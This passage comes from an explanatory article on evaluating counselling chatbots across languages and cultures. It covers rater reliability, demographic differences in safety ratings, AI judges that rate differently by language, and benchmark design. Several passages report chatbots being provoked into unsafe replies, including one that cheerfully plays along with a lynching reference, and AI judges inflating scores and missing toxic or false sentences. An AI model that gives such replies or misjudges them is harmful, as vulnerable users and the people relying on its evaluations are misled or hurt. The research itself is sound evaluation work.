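| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.39 | 90% |

The Chinese annotators agreed least about overall quality but most, by alpha, about empathy, so it makes little sense to call one language's raters more reliable in general. If alpha roughly equals the reliability of one rater, a benchmark would need about 12 Chinese annotators but only five English ones to reach a reliability of 0.80 on overall quality. For empathy, it could need fewer Chinese annotators than English ones.

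The French annotators gave the same answer about empathy in 97% of dialogues, yet their alpha was among the lowest. This can happen when few dialogues lack empathy. If two annotators each flag five dialogues out of 100 but never the same one, they still agree on 90. Two people who flag 5% at random would agree about as often, so a statistic that corrects for chance comes out near zero. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which uses two native speakers per country, has the same problem with its yes-or-no checks and reports percentages for them instead. A language in which chatbots rarely lack empathy can therefore have a low alpha even if its raters are excellent.

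Each language had two annotators, so one unusual annotator can account for any of these differences. Mendonça and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about languages, because both the annotators and the dialogue quality varied. In interviews, several annotators attributed their disagreements to personal opinion.

### Safety ratings and demographic groups

Separating group differences from individual ones requires much larger panels. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) assembled such panels for research on chatbot safety. In one part, 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. For another 990 conversations, they recruited raters in India and the United States. The chatbot is long obsolete,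 but the data still show how raters differ.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully plays along. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Several gaps this large would arise by chance among 350 conversations, but the history of lynching makes a real difference very plausible here.

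Across all conversations, however, race on its own had no clear effect on the ratings after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. In terms of the model above, the groups were about equally strict overall but may still have reacted differently to particular conversations. Comparing only the groups' averages would miss any such differences.

Broad demographic categories can also hide differences between raters. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were much less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to report a problem. If these two groups' ratings were averaged in a single "Asian" panel, the panel could appear to have no distinctive view.

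Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of content. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. No single correction for outsiders' strictness could fix both errors. *D3CODE* (2024) examined offensiveness ratings within and between world regions. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that gender, age and ethnicity predict safety ratings of AI-generated images. It also kept the raters' comments, which can help distinguish principled objections from careless ratings.

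A group's scores can be informative whatever its habits on a scale. For example, raters who rarely use the top of the scale can still rank cases sensibly. Using every score is no guarantee of this, since a rater may do so almost at random. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure whether a rater's higher harm scores go with more serious violations, as judged by trained raters or the rest of the crowd.

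All this research concerns safety or offensiveness, and much of it compares groups within the United States. It shows that group differences can depend on the item, so the same is plausible in counselling, but it can't show which counselling replies Koreans and Americans would rate differently.

### Lay users and clinically trained raters

Raters can disagree because of differences in training as much as differences in background. *What Users Cannot See* compares the two annotators from a counselling programme with 94 American adults who had no special role in mental health care. Both groups coded GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts for soothing, reframing and endorsement. The model replied in its default style, as a friend or as a therapist. Endorsement here means accepting the user's view of what happened and who was to blame.

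| Behaviour | Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | Cases confirmed by both trained raters that the lay majority found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

Endorsement was hard for everyone to rate. The study's AI judges rated the friend persona as endorsing more and reframing less than the therapist persona, but lay raters found the two about equally helpful.

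The 60% comes from only 30 confirmed cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Clinical training may not be the main reason for the gap, because the trained raters coded 60 replies each and could get used to the rubric, while each lay participant saw three. Agreeing with a user also isn't always a mistake, since some people have been treated unfairly.

The experts in the DICES dataset were also stricter than lay people. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations, and in most of these the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". These experts were company staff who write the safety guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect company policy rather than a better ability to recognise harm.

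A benchmark that uses clinicians as raters in one country and lay people in another could therefore show a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose a model endorses the user's view in 50 of 100 replies in both countries, and the clinicians identify exactly those 50. In the study, lay raters found 60% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 14% of the other replies. At those rates, they would report 37 cases, and the model would seem to endorse users' views less often in the second country.

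### Averaging or showing the disagreement

Averaging ratings works well for estimating what a typical counsellor in some group thinks. One psychiatrist's dislike of a phrase is then noise, which adding more raters reduces. Averaging also gives each chatbot a single score, which is useful to a clinic that wants to offer a chatbot and usually has to pick one.

Jafari and colleagues object that an average score may not reflect any rater's judgement. If Rater A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on the rubric means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction. Neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way. The researchers also argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it decides whose standards count and which users bear the risk when those standards are wrong.

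The majority label for the lynching conversation can depend on the racial mix of the raters. At the rates above, 53% of a pool with equal numbers of Black and White raters would call it unsafe, and so would a majority vote. With 80 White and 20 Black raters, the figure would fall to 43% and the label would change, even though each group's rate stayed the same. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a reanalysis of the 350 conversations, also identifies perspectives that a majority vote would suppress.

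As an alternative, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their clinical outlook before rating, and that researchers keep the ratings for each outlook separate. This is worth trying, but their own study had only one psychiatrist per outlook. Two safety-first psychiatrists might disagree as much as Raters A and C did, and readers of the separate scores would mistake personal habits for schools of thought. Publishing several scores also lets a company advertise the most flattering one.

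Averaging ranks instead of scores, as *XL-SafetyBench* does to select items, is a partial solution. It removes differences in strictness, because a strict rater's favourite reply still ranks first, but two groups with opposite preferences would still cancel each other out.

When raters judge safety, an average can hide the most useful information. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have the same average as scores of 4, 4 and 3, but in the first case one clinician may have noticed something dangerous. Jafari and colleagues sensibly recommend reviewing replies more closely when raters disagree sharply. Automatically failing every reply that any rater flags would be a mistake, because larger panels raise more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a panel of three will fail 14% of them and a panel of ten will fail 40%. Chatbots would then seem more dangerous in languages with more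 raters.

Separate rankings for two cultures are useful if raters disagree more between the cultures than within them. A team can test this by randomly splitting each culture's panel of raters in half and comparing the halves' scores. If the two Korean halves differ from each other as much as they differ from the American halves, there is little reason to publish a "Korean" ranking. If the Korean halves agree with each other but differ from the American ones, a combined average would hide which model suits Korean users better.

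## How AI judges score counselling in different languages

Splitting panels in half takes more raters than most benchmark developers can recruit in one language, let alone two. An AI judge can score thousands of replies in an afternoon, so many teams use one instead. Much less research covers how well AI judges work outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) counts 650 language-technology papers that mention AI judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual settings or in languages with little training data, and only one of those 33 combined the verdicts of several judges.

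An AI judge that scores every reply half a point too high can still compare two languages fairly. The comparison becomes misleading when the judge scores replies too high in one language and too low in the other.

### English and Ukrainian replies in SPLIT

Anna Chorna built *SPLIT* after noticing that a Telegram support bot gave different kinds of answers in English and Ukrainian. Its 500 prompts cover stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension, and each exists in both languages. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answered every prompt in both languages, for a total of 3,000 replies. An AI jury of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, naturalness and cultural grounding. Cultural grounding means taking the user's language and cultural background into account. A native Ukrainian speaker with near-native English scored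 300 randomly chosen replies on the same criteria.

These are the average scores for cultural grounding:

| Model | Annotator, English | Annotator, Ukrainian | Jury, English | Jury, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| Llama | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

From English to Ukrainian, the annotator's average fell by 1.20 for Gemini and 1.10 for Llama, while the jury's rose by 0.72 and 0.58. A team with only the jury's scores would conclude that all three models suit Ukrainian users better than English-speaking ones. Going by the annotator, that is true only of DeepSeek, and only slightly. (The paper's text misstates a few of these gaps, so the figures here come from its tables.)

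Chorna suggests that the jury rewards coherence, politeness and following instructions, whereas a person notices stock phrases and comfort that sounds translated. That could explain why the jury was generous in Ukrainian, but not why it gave all three models much lower scores than the annotator did in English. Perhaps the jury gave credit for cultural grounding simply because a reply to a Ukrainian message was in Ukrainian. It's less obvious whose culture an English reply should fit, so the jury may have found little to credit.

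The rubric may have added to the confusion because it uses one set of score descriptions for all three criteria. A 5 on any of them requires natural flow, subtle idioms of distress and attention to the person's background, so a rater who found a reply clumsy could also mark it down for cultural grounding.

On naturalness, both the jury and the annotator scored Llama lower in Ukrainian, but the jury's scores fell by only 0.16, compared with 1.76 for the annotator's.

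### Comparing the judge's error in two languages

To find out whether a judge favours one language, a team needs its error in each language and the difference between the two:

difference in errors = (jury − annotator, in Ukrainian) − (jury − annotator, in English)

For Gemini's cultural grounding, the jury was 0.82 points above the annotator in Ukrainian and 1.10 below in English. The difference is 0.82 − (−1.10), or 1.92 points in favour of Ukrainian. A result of zero would mean that the jury was equally generous or harsh in both languages. This is the full set, calculated from the published averages:

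| Model | Empathy | Naturalness | Cultural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.43 | +0.26 | +0.65 |
| Gemini | +0.62 | +1.14 | +1.92 |
| Llama | +0.88 | +1.60 | +1.68 |
| **Average** | **+0.36** | **+1.00** | **+1.42** |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the jury's averages cover all 500 replies per model and language, while the annotator's cover only about 50. If the annotator's scores had a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone could easily produce differences of up to 0.4. That makes DeepSeek's results on empathy and naturalness doubtful, but the large values for Gemini and Llama are well outside that range.

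In *SPLIT*, the AI jury scored cultural grounding about 0.80 lower than the annotator in English and 0.62 higher in Ukrainian. These differences nearly cancel out when the languages are combined, so the average error of only −0.11 makes the jury look almost unbiased.

The jury did better at ranking models within Ukrainian. On all three criteria, it ranked DeepSeek first, Gemini second and Llama third, as the annotator did. In English, its order didn't match the annotator's on any criterion. So a clinic in Kyiv that used the jury to choose a model would have picked the one the annotator preferred, even though the same scores can't show whether Ukrainian users get worse support than English-speaking ones. The match is weak evidence that the jury ranks models reliably, because there were only three models and the jury scored Gemini and Llama within 0.01 of each other on two of the criteria.

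### How pooling two languages lowers a correlation

Across the 300 replies, the correlation between the annotator's scores and the jury's was 0.198 for empathy, 0.149 for naturalness and −0.095 for cultural grounding. The last correlation isn't significantly different from zero, and Chorna concludes there is no evidence the jury can predict human judgements of cultural grounding.

But each correlation pools English and Ukrainian replies, which can hide agreement within a language. Take four invented replies:

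| Reply | Annotator | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker English reply | 3 | 2 |
| Better English reply | 4 | 3 |
| Weaker Ukrainian reply | 2 | 3 |
| Better Ukrainian reply | 3 | 4 |

Within each language, the correlation between the annotator's and the jury's scores is 1, because they agree on which reply is better. Across all four replies, the correlation is 0, because the annotator scores the Ukrainian replies a point lower than the English ones, while the jury scores them a point higher, which cancels out the agreement within each language.

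Covariance measures how far two sets of scores move together. When each language has the same number of replies, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the languages plus a quarter of the product of the two shifts in average score. In the example, that is 0.25 + (−1 × 1)/4 = 0. In *SPLIT*, the annotator's average for cultural grounding fell by 0.70 across the three models and the jury's rose by 0.72, so pooling lowers the covariance by about 0.13.

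How much pooling the languages lowers the correlation depends on how widely the scores vary within each language, which the paper doesn't report. If the standard deviations were 0.8 for the annotator and 0.5 for the jury, a correlation of about 0.19 within each language would become −0.095 after pooling. The jury might then be about as good at judging cultural grounding as empathy, though not very good at either. The evaluation data are public, so anyone can calculate the correlation for each language.

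The negative correlation shows that the annotator and the jury disagreed about which language had the better replies, but it can't show whether the jury can tell a good Ukrainian reply from a bad one.

### What a single annotator leaves uncertain

All these calculations treat the annotator's scores as correct, but another Ukrainian might have scored the replies differently. With only one annotator, there is no way to estimate how reliable the scores are. If they were as unreliable as a single Korean psychiatrist's ratings of the best small model's cultural appropriateness, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with them at only about 0.35.

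The annotator may also have been stricter in Ukrainian. People often notice slightly wrong phrasing in their native language that they would miss in a foreign one, even one they speak well. If so, part of the drop in scores from English to Ukrainian comes from stricter scoring rather than worse replies.

If the annotator had taken a fixed amount off every Ukrainian reply, DeepSeek's scores would have fallen too, but they rose. Relative to DeepSeek, the annotator's cultural grounding scores fell by 1.40 for Gemini and 1.30 for Llama, while the jury's fell by 0.13 and 0.27. Any fixed strictness or generosity towards a language cancels out in these relative figures, so it can't fully explain why the annotator and jury disagreed. A personal liking for DeepSeek's Ukrainian style could explain it, and the paper doesn't mention whether the annotator knew which model had written each reply.

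The English scores need the same caution because a Ukrainian annotator judged how well the English replies fit an English-speaking user's background. Native English speakers might have been as critical of those replies as the annotator was of the Ukrainian ones.

### Four AI judges and 15 Japanese experts

A larger human panel makes it easier to tell whether an AI judge is really too generous. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 Japanese counselling experts rate 18 simulated sessions about problems at work. Claude 3 Opus played the clients. The counsellor was GPT-4 Turbo with a minimal prompt, GPT-4 Turbo with a structured prompt, or Claude 3 Opus with a structured prompt. The structured prompt required two reflections before each question. Eight to ten experts rated each session without knowing which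 version of the counsellor they were reading.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 then scored every session three times. On a five-point scale, their average scores for overall quality were 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the panel's.

| Rater | GPT-4 Turbo, minimal prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
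| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

Subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's scores wouldn't fix this. The experts rated GPT-4 Turbo's sessions 0.83 points higher with the structured prompt than with the minimal one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rated the sessions almost half a point lower with the structured prompt, so a developer who relied on either judge would have kept the minimal prompt.

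The judges did much better on some of the specific criteria from the MITI. For partnership, the experts gave the minimal-prompt sessions 2.09 and the judges gave them between 1.50 and 2.61. All four judges also scored partnership higher with the structured prompt, as the experts did. Yet they gave the minimal-prompt sessions 4.0 or more overall. Claude Opus 4.8's average scores across all 18 sessions were within 0.1 of the panel's for partnership and for encouraging clients to voice their own reasons for change.

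### Why consistent scores can still be wrong

Developers often run a judge several times and take similar scores as a good sign. Kiuchi and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between repeated runs ranged from 0.84 to 0.96 for three of the criteria and from 0.51 to 0.82 for overall quality.

Suppose experts rate three sessions 2, 3 and 3.5, and an AI judge gives them 4.5, 4 and 5 on every run. The ICC between runs is 1, even though the judge scores every session far too high and ranks the first two in the wrong order. An error that recurs in every run looks like a real property of the session because the calculation doesn't use the experts' ratings.

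The judges' written reasons suggest where such errors came from. They often listed a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan as strengths, while the experts criticised directive advice and shallow reflection of the client's feelings. If a judge scores tidy conversations higher, it will do so again on the next run.

Individual experts were much less consistent with one another than a judge was with itself. A single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales. Averaging over the panel raised it to around 0.8, so the panel's averages are a reasonable standard of comparison for those four.

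The fifth scale rated how counsellors responded when clients argued for staying as they were. A single expert's reliability on this scale was only 0.03, probably because the simulated clients hardly ever resisted. All four judges still gave average scores above 4, even though the counsellors had barely had a chance to show this skill.

The sessions date from April 2024, and the panel included some of the paper's co-authors. Kiuchi and colleagues studied only Japanese and say they make no claim about cultural differences.

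### Judges also overrate replies in English

Most of the judges that Li and colleagues tested overrated English replies as well as Japanese ones, so a poor understanding of Japanese counselling is unlikely to be the only cause of the high scores. The judges overrated factual consistency most, often giving perfect or near-perfect scores whatever the reply contained. When the researchers asked them to pick out problematic sentences, most found none of the toxic or false ones that at least two practitioners had flagged.

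In a further test, eight AI judges checked the replies to questions that practitioners had written to provoke specific failures. The highest F1 was only 0.50. The highest accuracy was 74%, about the same as a judge would get by never reporting a failure, since the practitioners found the targeted failure in about 26% of the replies.

Overrating may indicate cultural bias only if it is greater in some languages than in others. If a judge scores counselling 0.8 points too high in English and 1.3 points too high in Japanese, only the extra 0.5 points needs an explanation specific to Japanese. Subtracting Li and colleagues' results from Kiuchi's would not isolate this difference, because the studies used different judges, rubrics and kinds of conversation.

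Even in a well-matched comparison, the extra half point could come from a stricter Japanese panel or an AI judge that reads Japanese poorly, rather than from cultural differences.

### Where AI judges and people agree

The most encouraging results outside English come from *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 and two graduate students with psychology-related training rated 522 simulated counselling dialogues on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception of the client's feelings. The dialogues were almost certainly in Chinese. The paper doesn't name the language, but its client profiles come from a benchmark that *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as grounded in the Chinese language and social context.

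Weighted kappa was 0.770 between the AI judge and one student, 0.877 between the judge and the other student, and 0.675 between the two students. All three raters ranked the three AI counsellors in the same order, and the judge's average score was within 0.05 points of each student's.

The three kappas are close to what would be expected if kappas behave like correlations and the judge captured exactly what the two students' ratings had in common. Under those assumptions, the students' agreement with each other should equal the product of the judge's kappas with each student, which is 0.770 × 0.877 = 0.675. The same calculation comes within 0.02 of the students' agreement on each of the four criteria.

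The students could share the same mistakes, and experienced counsellors might have rated the dialogues differently. The students' averages were also around 4 out of 5, which left a generous judge less room to overrate than in the Japanese study. The rubric may also have helped, because it made 3 the default score, required clear evidence for a 4 or 5, and required raters to record a passage supporting each score.

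Yang and colleagues recommend using the judge alongside human raters, not instead of them. Its errors varied slightly between counsellors. It scored one system 0.10 points higher than the first student did and another 0.17 points lower, which could matter when two systems have similar scores. Still, the study shows that a judge can track human ratings closely in a language other than English.

*What Users Cannot See* reports fairly good agreement in English between two AI judges and the average of its two clinically trained raters, with weighted kappas from 0.63 to 0.72. On endorsement, the judges agreed with that average more than the two raters agreed with each other. The researchers warn against concluding that the judges are better than people, because averaging removes some of each rater's quirks and makes the result easier to match.

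### Criteria that judges score well and badly

Agreement also depends on the criterion. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compares scores from four AI judges with those from its human experts on replies to English messages. The researchers averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations, then calculated both versions of the ICC. The table shows the range across the four judges.

| Criterion | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
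|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

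For guidance and informativeness, the judges ranked the models in much the same order as the experts did. Their empathy rankings were also good, but their empathy scores were far too high. A team could correct those scores by subtracting the average error, as long as it measured the error separately in each language. Applying a correction measured in English to the *SPLIT* jury's cultural grounding scores would have raised Ukrainian scores that were already too high.

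The experts' average safety scores for all nine models were between 4.46 and 4.96, so the AI judges had little difference to detect. The judges' poor results for safety are therefore weaker evidence against them, but a developer still couldn't use them to find the safest model.

Even the good results are imprecise because they cover only nine models. GPT-4o's consistency of 0.84 on empathy, for example, has a margin of error from 0.33 to 0.89. Averaging over 1,000 conversations also cancels out most of the errors on individual replies, so a judge that ranks models correctly by their averages might still miss a reply that puts someone in danger.

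### One reply in six languages

Researchers can check whether a judge is consistent across languages by giving it the same reply in each one, which requires no human ratings. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put English questions and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi for *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six judges then answered yes-or-no questions about each reply. Most of the material concerned advice and decisions in areas such as finance, not counselling.

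The judges were least consistent across languages when scoring cultural sensitivity. On the advice questions, four of the six judges had a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.09 and 0.36 across the six languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.75. Five of the six reached at least 0.66 when scoring whether a reply contained enough warnings, which a judge can check by looking for particular sentences.

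The sixth judge, GPT-4o mini, gave every reply the same answer on cultural sensitivity, so its perfect consistency across languages was uninformative. The other judges' inconsistency may not all have been error, because machine translation can make a reply less suitable for its reader. The study had no human ratings to establish which of a judge's conflicting answers was right.

The judges also disagreed with one another, which is a common reason for using a jury of several judges. Combining their scores partly cancels out the mistakes that differ between judges, but not the ones they share. The average overall quality score from Kiuchi and colleagues' four judges would still have been 1.5 points higher than the Japanese panel's.

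A judge's accuracy can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before using them. For a counselling benchmark, that means paying for expert ratings in every language, including those where the team had hoped an AI judge would replace the experts.

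## How to build a benchmark whose scores can be compared

Expert ratings are expensive, so a team should decide which comparison it needs before paying for them. A clinic in Seoul choosing a chatbot needs a reliable ranking of how chatbots perform in Korean. A developer who wants to know whether Korean users get worse support than American ones needs scores on a common scale, which take much more work to produce.

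### Three designs

| Design | Comparisons it permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One translated benchmark | Models within each language, and one model across languages, but only on the original culture's problems | Translation and bilingual review |
| Separate local benchmarks | Models within each culture | New scenarios and criteria for every culture |
| Shared core with local additions | Models within each culture on everything, and across cultures on the core | Translating the core and writing the local additions |

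With the first and third designs, comparing averages across cultures also requires a check on whether the panels are equally strict.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested how well a translated benchmark can replace a local one. They ran 29 models on translations of MMLU, an English-language test of general knowledge, and on tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where the local test covered similar school subjects, the two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of up to 0.89. For questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, so the two tests ordered about one pair of models in four differently. (The Swedish questions were also the only ones with open-ended answers, which may explain part of the difference.)

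Strong models do well on almost any test, which is enough to make rankings agree. After the researchers controlled for model size and language proficiency, scores on translated tests still clearly helped to predict scores on local tests in four of seven comparisons, but not for the Swedish facts. If counselling works similarly, translated scenarios may be adequate for testing whether a model notices suicidal intent, but much less adequate for testing how it responds to a quarrel over what a daughter-in-law owes her husband's parents.

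A locally written test can match human judgements better than a translated one, but it doesn't necessarily measure the right thing. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on a Chinese-made knowledge test correlated at 0.68 with human judgements of the models in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated tests. But exam questions from local sources have little to do with what people want from a chatbot, and *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a slight to moderate negative correlation between users' preferences and scores on INCLUDE, a collection of such questions.

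A team that can afford local work in only a few languages might first use a cheap translation test to help choose them. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes using how well models translate to identify the languages where they are likely to struggle. Such a test can't replace a counselling benchmark in those languages.

### Shared and local topics in XL-SafetyBench

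*XL-SafetyBench*, from May 2026, combines shared and local topics for ten countries, using one language for each. It tests safety and cultural sensitivity, not counselling. In one part, users try to trick a model into giving harmful answers on 25 topics that are the same everywhere, such as voice phishing, and 25 that are specific to each country, such as fraud involving the large deposits that Korean tenants pay. The other part hides a cultural mistake in an ordinary request. For example, a user in Türkiye mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which people there consider disrespectful.

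Language models with web search proposed the local topics, and models also drafted the test cases. Two native speakers per country then rejected unsuitable candidates and ranked the rest. This is much cheaper than having experts write everything, but people who choose from a list may be unable to add a taboo the models missed.

Each country got its own requests even on the 25 shared topics, so those topics are less of a common core than they seem. Across all 50 topics, ten leading models gave unsafe answers to 57% of the attacks for the United Arab Emirates and 34.5% for the US. The models may be less safe in Arabic, or the Emirati attacks may have been harder to resist. A common core would need some of the same requests in every country.

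An AI judge, GPT-5.2, scored the responses. To check its scores, one native annotator in each of seven countries labelled 100 responses to attacks and 50 responses to cultural scenarios. The judge agreed with the annotators on 82.9% of the attack responses (kappa 0.66) and 87.6% of the cultural ones (kappa 0.75). These figures pool all seven countries, so they could hide poor agreement in one. For example, agreement of 90% in six countries and 73% in the seventh would also give 87.6% overall. Adding India and the Emirates raised the cultural kappa from 0.72 to 0.75, so the judge probably didn't fail badly in both.

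Nobody checked the judge in France, Indonesia or Türkiye, although Türkiye had the second-lowest score for cultural sensitivity. The researchers also changed labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking of models stayed stable. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, such as a consistent misreading of Turkish.

### Writing scenarios and reviewing criteria

A team building a counselling benchmark can start with problems that people in each culture have already described. Faria and colleagues collected 135 usable cases from 160 episodes of a Bangladeshi television programme in which psychologists answer viewers' questions, and another 50 from students at a private university. They note that these sources underrepresent rural communities, ethnic minorities and older people, so another team might add cases from village clinics.

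Editing local cases can remove some of the language that makes them valuable. The Bangladeshi annotators replaced emojis, abbreviations and regional expressions with standard Bangla, which makes the text consistent. But a benchmark meant to test whether a model understands how someone in Sylhet writes about despair needs the original wording.

Scenarios should also mention cultural details in passing, as real users do. The ten leading models in *XL-SafetyBench* detected 83% of the cultural mistakes in short, direct questions, but only 50% when the same mistakes were included in a larger request. The longer prompts differed in other ways too, but a team that tests only direct questions could easily overestimate how well its model detects such mistakes.

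Before any training on the rubric, counsellors in each culture decide which criteria to keep, reword, drop or add. Criteria that counsellors in every culture accept go into the core, and the rest become local additions.

Unmind, which makes a wellbeing assistant called Nova, describes a framework that starts from published research. By the company's account, the framework tests more than 340 criteria across 16 countries and regions, using simulated users in 90 test cases. Unmind reports minimal variation across eight runs of each case, but this consistency doesn't show that the criteria suit Vietnamese users, for example. If the cases were divided evenly, each country or region would have fewer than six.

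### Whether one cultural criterion is enough

The quickest way to adapt a rubric is to add a criterion for culture. Faria and colleagues' rubric includes cultural appropriateness alongside empathy, clarity and ethics. A 5 for cultural appropriateness requires a reply that fits Bangladeshi norms and values. But a 5 for empathy still requires "fully validating" the user's feelings, and a 5 for ethics requires actively promoting the user's agency.

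Suppose raters use this rubric for two replies to the woman whose father wants her to take over the bakery. The scores are invented.

| Criterion | Reply that explores only her wishes | Reply that involves her family |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics | 5 | 3 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 2 | 5 |
| **Average without the cultural criterion** | **5.00** | **3.67** |
| **Average with it** | **4.25** | **4.00** |

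Adding the cultural criterion cuts the first reply's lead from 1.33 points to 0.25. The first reply still scores higher despite its weaker cultural fit, because the new criterion makes up only a quarter of the score and two of the other criteria favour the first reply.

In the Bangladeshi project, a reply needed an average score of 4 to pass the AI judge. A reply with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would therefore pass, even if the 1 was for cultural appropriateness and meant that the reply might offend the user. The psychologists' review could have caught such a reply, but a minimum score on every criterion would be a simple extra safeguard.

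A minimum score wouldn't fix an empathy criterion that rewards the wrong thing, so local counsellors have to review the original criteria as well as the new one. They may decide to keep the original criteria. The two Bangladeshi psychologists who wrote model replies also emphasised emotional validation, so this part of the rubric isn't necessarily foreign to Bangladesh. Reporting the cultural score separately also helps developers, because the overall average would have hidden that it was the lowest of the four scores for all three models.

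### Anchor replies that both panels score

Once the core criteria are settled, the team needs a way to tell whether low scores come from a strict panel or from weak replies. To help with this, every panel scores the same fixed set of anchor replies, whichever models the team is testing. For a comparison of Korean and English, counsellors might write 20 replies in each language, and bilingual clinicians would translate each set into the other language. The Korean and English panels would then each score all 40 on the core criteria without knowing where each reply came from. The number of raters each panel needs depends on how well its members agree.

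Suppose the Korean panel scores the anchors 0.4 points lower on average. If the gap is about the same for Korean and English originals, the Korean panel is probably stricter. If the gap is 0.1 for Korean originals and 0.7 for English ones, each panel may be taking 0.3 points off translated text. These penalties cancel out in the average if they are the same in both directions and each language supplies the same number of originals. The same pattern would appear if each panel preferred replies from its own culture, so the team should also ask bilingual raters to score some of the replies in their original language.

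The anchors need to range from harmful to excellent. In the PETS study, Chinese and English ratings were similar for empathic systems but far apart for the others. If two counselling panels differed in this way, subtracting a fixed amount, such as 0.4, from every score would correct good replies too much and bad ones too little.

### Correcting the AI judge in each language

Human panels can score only some of a benchmark's thousands of replies, so an AI judge has to score the rest. Teams often check the judge in too few languages. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 23 of 33 multilingual papers compared their judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. One team, for example, built a judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English.

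Benchmark builders need an outside reference, such as human ratings, to detect errors that all their AI judges share. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the same software tasks in eight languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o scored them 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. The researchers' method removes such differences between judges without any human ratings. But if all six judges scored the Swahili tasks five points too low, the method would leave that error in place.

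Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human ratings with a large number of AI ones. The human-rated sample shows how far off the judge is, and the team uses that error to correct the judge's average on the larger set:

corrected average = judge's average on the large set + (panel's average − judge's average, both on the sample)

Suppose that the judge scores 1,000 of a model's replies in each language. The judge and the local panel both score another 100, chosen at random. These numbers are invented:

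| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 1,000 replies | 4.30 | 4.20 |
| Judge, sample of 100 | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| Panel, same sample | 3.85 | 3.40 |
| Correction | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| **Corrected average** | **3.90** | **3.30** |

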